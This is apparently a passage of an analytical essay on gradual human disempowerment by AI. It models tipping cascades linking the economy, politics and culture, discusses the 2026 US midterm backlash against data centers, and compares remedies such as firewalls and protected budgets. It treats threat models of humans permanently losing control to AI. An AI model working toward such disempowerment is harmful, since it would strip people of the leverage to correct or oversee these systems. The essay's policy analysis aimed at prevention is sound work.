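Jedlička's charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and protest, and believe people can still intervene. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and asks when stabilizing feedback can no longer contain the damage. Both include such feedback in their accounts but expect it to weaken, so the disagreement is about how long it will last. If the stabilizing link in the chain had a 50% chance of failing and becoming destabilizing, the chance of a full cascade would be about 1.4%, more than half the chance without any stabilizing link.

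Jedlička also expects disempowerment to vary between countries, partly because traditions of protecting workers, such as the European Union's, may soften the shock. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that limit AI to preserve human influence may fall behind economically, which would leave the most power with countries whose people have the least influence. Competition would then act as a destabilizing link between countries, and its strength would depend partly on whether they could agree on common limits.

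### The political reaction in 2026

The November 2026 US midterm elections tested whether people would react while they still had most of their leverage. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about AI data centers contributed to their victories. Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Democrats who had taken a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026).

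Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertising about holding technology companies accountable. It found only two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. Some candidates in 2026 called for a pause on data centers.

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, lost their races. The link from AI wealth to politics therefore seems to have been weak in this election.

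The evidence for an AI backlash is nevertheless easy to overstate. Mills quotes a Republican pollster who found that only 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI. But congressional Republicans tended to support data centers, so the losses may only reflect a bad year for their party. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the issue.

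When the same pollster asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A Democratic adviser quoted by Mills thought voters were angry less about any particular use of AI than about a world that seemed to be slipping out of their control. This fits Jedlička's point that people react to what they expect. But blocking a data center in one town may only move it to another, and the new Congress has not yet passed any laws.

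A stronger reply to Jedlička is that such reactions depend on leverage that people may lose. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* describes threats that weaken people's ability to respond to them, much as HIV attacks the immune system. To respond, people must understand the problem, be able to act, and coordinate. The essay argues that the point of no return usually comes well before they have lost all these abilities. American voters still had them in 2026, but Kulveit and colleagues expect an AI-equipped state to become better at predicting and preventing unrest, which would make it harder for people to act and coordinate.

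Suppose a share *a* of workers has lost its leverage, and this pushes politics toward tipping with a force of *a*. The reaction requires both people with a grievance and people who still have leverage, so its force in this example is 2*a*(1 − *a*), which grows until half of workers have lost their leverage and then fades.

| Workers without leverage | Push toward tipping | Reaction against it |
|---|---|---|
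| 20% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.32 |

The reaction is equally strong at 20% and 80%, but at 80% it is far too weak to overcome the forces it opposes. A strong protest movement would therefore offer little reassurance without some measure of those forces.

Voters might keep their influence without working, as the example of pensioners suggests, in which case the reaction would fade less. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers another reason for optimism. Gradual change gives people time to understand the problem, and they could use advanced AI to solve it. People would learn more by waiting, but in this example they would have to act before half of the workers lost their leverage.

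### Do the three domains tip at all?

Jedlička's objection would matter less if the changes were easy to reverse anyway. The three domains meet the requirements for tipping to different degrees.

| Domain | Self-reinforcing feedback | Threshold | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Plausible: people train less for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes replacing them more attractive | Likely for single jobs, doubtful for the whole economy | Likely while AI is cheaper than people |
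| Politics | Plausible: those in power can weaken their opponents | Plausible, if rulers need a minimum number of people to enforce orders | Likely, if rulers control automated forces |
| Culture | Likely: people follow what others do | Found in small experiments | Uncertain: a committed minority can overturn a convention |

Politics looks like the strongest candidate for a tipping point. The economy is more doubtful, because jobs differ so much that labor's leverage would probably decline gradually. The decline might last only because AI stayed cheap, which would not be hysteresis. If AI became expensive again and employers could quickly rehire people, the decline would be reversible. It would show hysteresis if they couldn't, for example because a generation had never learned the necessary skills.

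A gradual economic change could still tip politics. In the cusp model with a link of 0.2, if politics is under a pressure of 0.45 and the economy's state drifts smoothly from −1 to 0, the political threshold falls from 0.585 to 0.385, and politics tips about two-thirds of the way through. This is not strictly a tipping cascade, because the economy never tipped. If the economy later recovered just as gradually, politics could remain tipped.

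Disempowerment could also become permanent without a threshold in any domain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way ever to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the loss could become effectively irreversible, but they leave where any tipping points lie to future research. Their warning therefore depends more on the loss lasting than on it happening suddenly.

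### Three kinds of remedy

Governments could make politics harder to tip, cut its links to other domains, or strengthen the links that stabilize it. The table shows how much pressure politics could withstand under each remedy, again with a link of 0.2 connecting the economy to politics. The sizes of the remedies are illustrative.

| Remedy | Political threshold, economy intact | Political threshold, economy tipped |
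|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.153 |
| Raise the threshold by 0.1 | 0.685 | 0.253 |
| Cut the link | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Add a stabilizing reaction of strength 0.1 | 0.585 | 0.369 |
| Block only the harmful push | 0.585 | 0.385 |

At a pressure of 0.2, politics would tip after the economy if the government did nothing, but any of the four remedies would prevent this. At a pressure of 0.45, cutting the link would itself tip politics, even with the economy intact. Its threshold would fall from 0.585 to 0.385 because the link also carries the protection that workers' leverage gives democracy.

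This drawback is easy to miss in the form of the model used by Wunderling and colleagues, where cutting the link seems to leave the threshold at 0.385. If that figure already included the protection from workers' leverage, cutting the link would actually lower the threshold to 0.185.

Sahoo proposes "firewalls" between domains: controls on the flow of capital, limits on corporate political speech, and cultural institutions free from economic and political pressure. Their effect would depend on what they blocked. A ban on political spending that covered only companies could stop the owners of automated industry from buying influence, but one that also covered unions would remove one of the ways workers protect democracy. A rule that kept governments out of culture would prevent censorship, but it might also stop them from funding a local newspaper that had lost its subscribers.

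Even a well-designed firewall could not preserve protection that had already disappeared, so the threshold in the last row of the table still falls when the economy tips. Firewalls would also do little about a shared driver, such as AI that makes surveillance cheap.

Raising the threshold helps wherever the pressure comes from, much as capital protects a bank from many kinds of loss. Sahoo suggests giving institutions that work on prevention a constitutionally protected budget and requiring human deliberation on the most important decisions. Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, but warn that a government more responsive to public opinion would also be more vulnerable to harmful changes in culture. In the cusp model, this vulnerability would be represented by a stronger link from culture to politics.

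A tax on AI revenue that paid for human participation in important work could be a stabilizing link, because it would raise more money as automation spread. Unlike a protest, it would not require people to organize again each year. But a government that no longer depended on its citizens could repeal it, and companies would have more reason to evade it as AI profits grew. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

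Some stabilizing links may be weaker than they look. Sahoo warns that formal procedures for challenging AI decisions could make those decisions seem legitimate even if challenges almost never succeeded. The share of challenges that change a decision would measure protection better than the number of complaints.

Voters could use their current leverage to pass rules that would still work if that leverage declined. For example, a protected budget that only a large majority could change would turn a temporary reaction into a higher tipping threshold. Requiring a large majority would also make mistakes harder to correct, so it is better suited to protecting courts, elections and independent oversight than to fixing detailed policies for a fast-changing technology.
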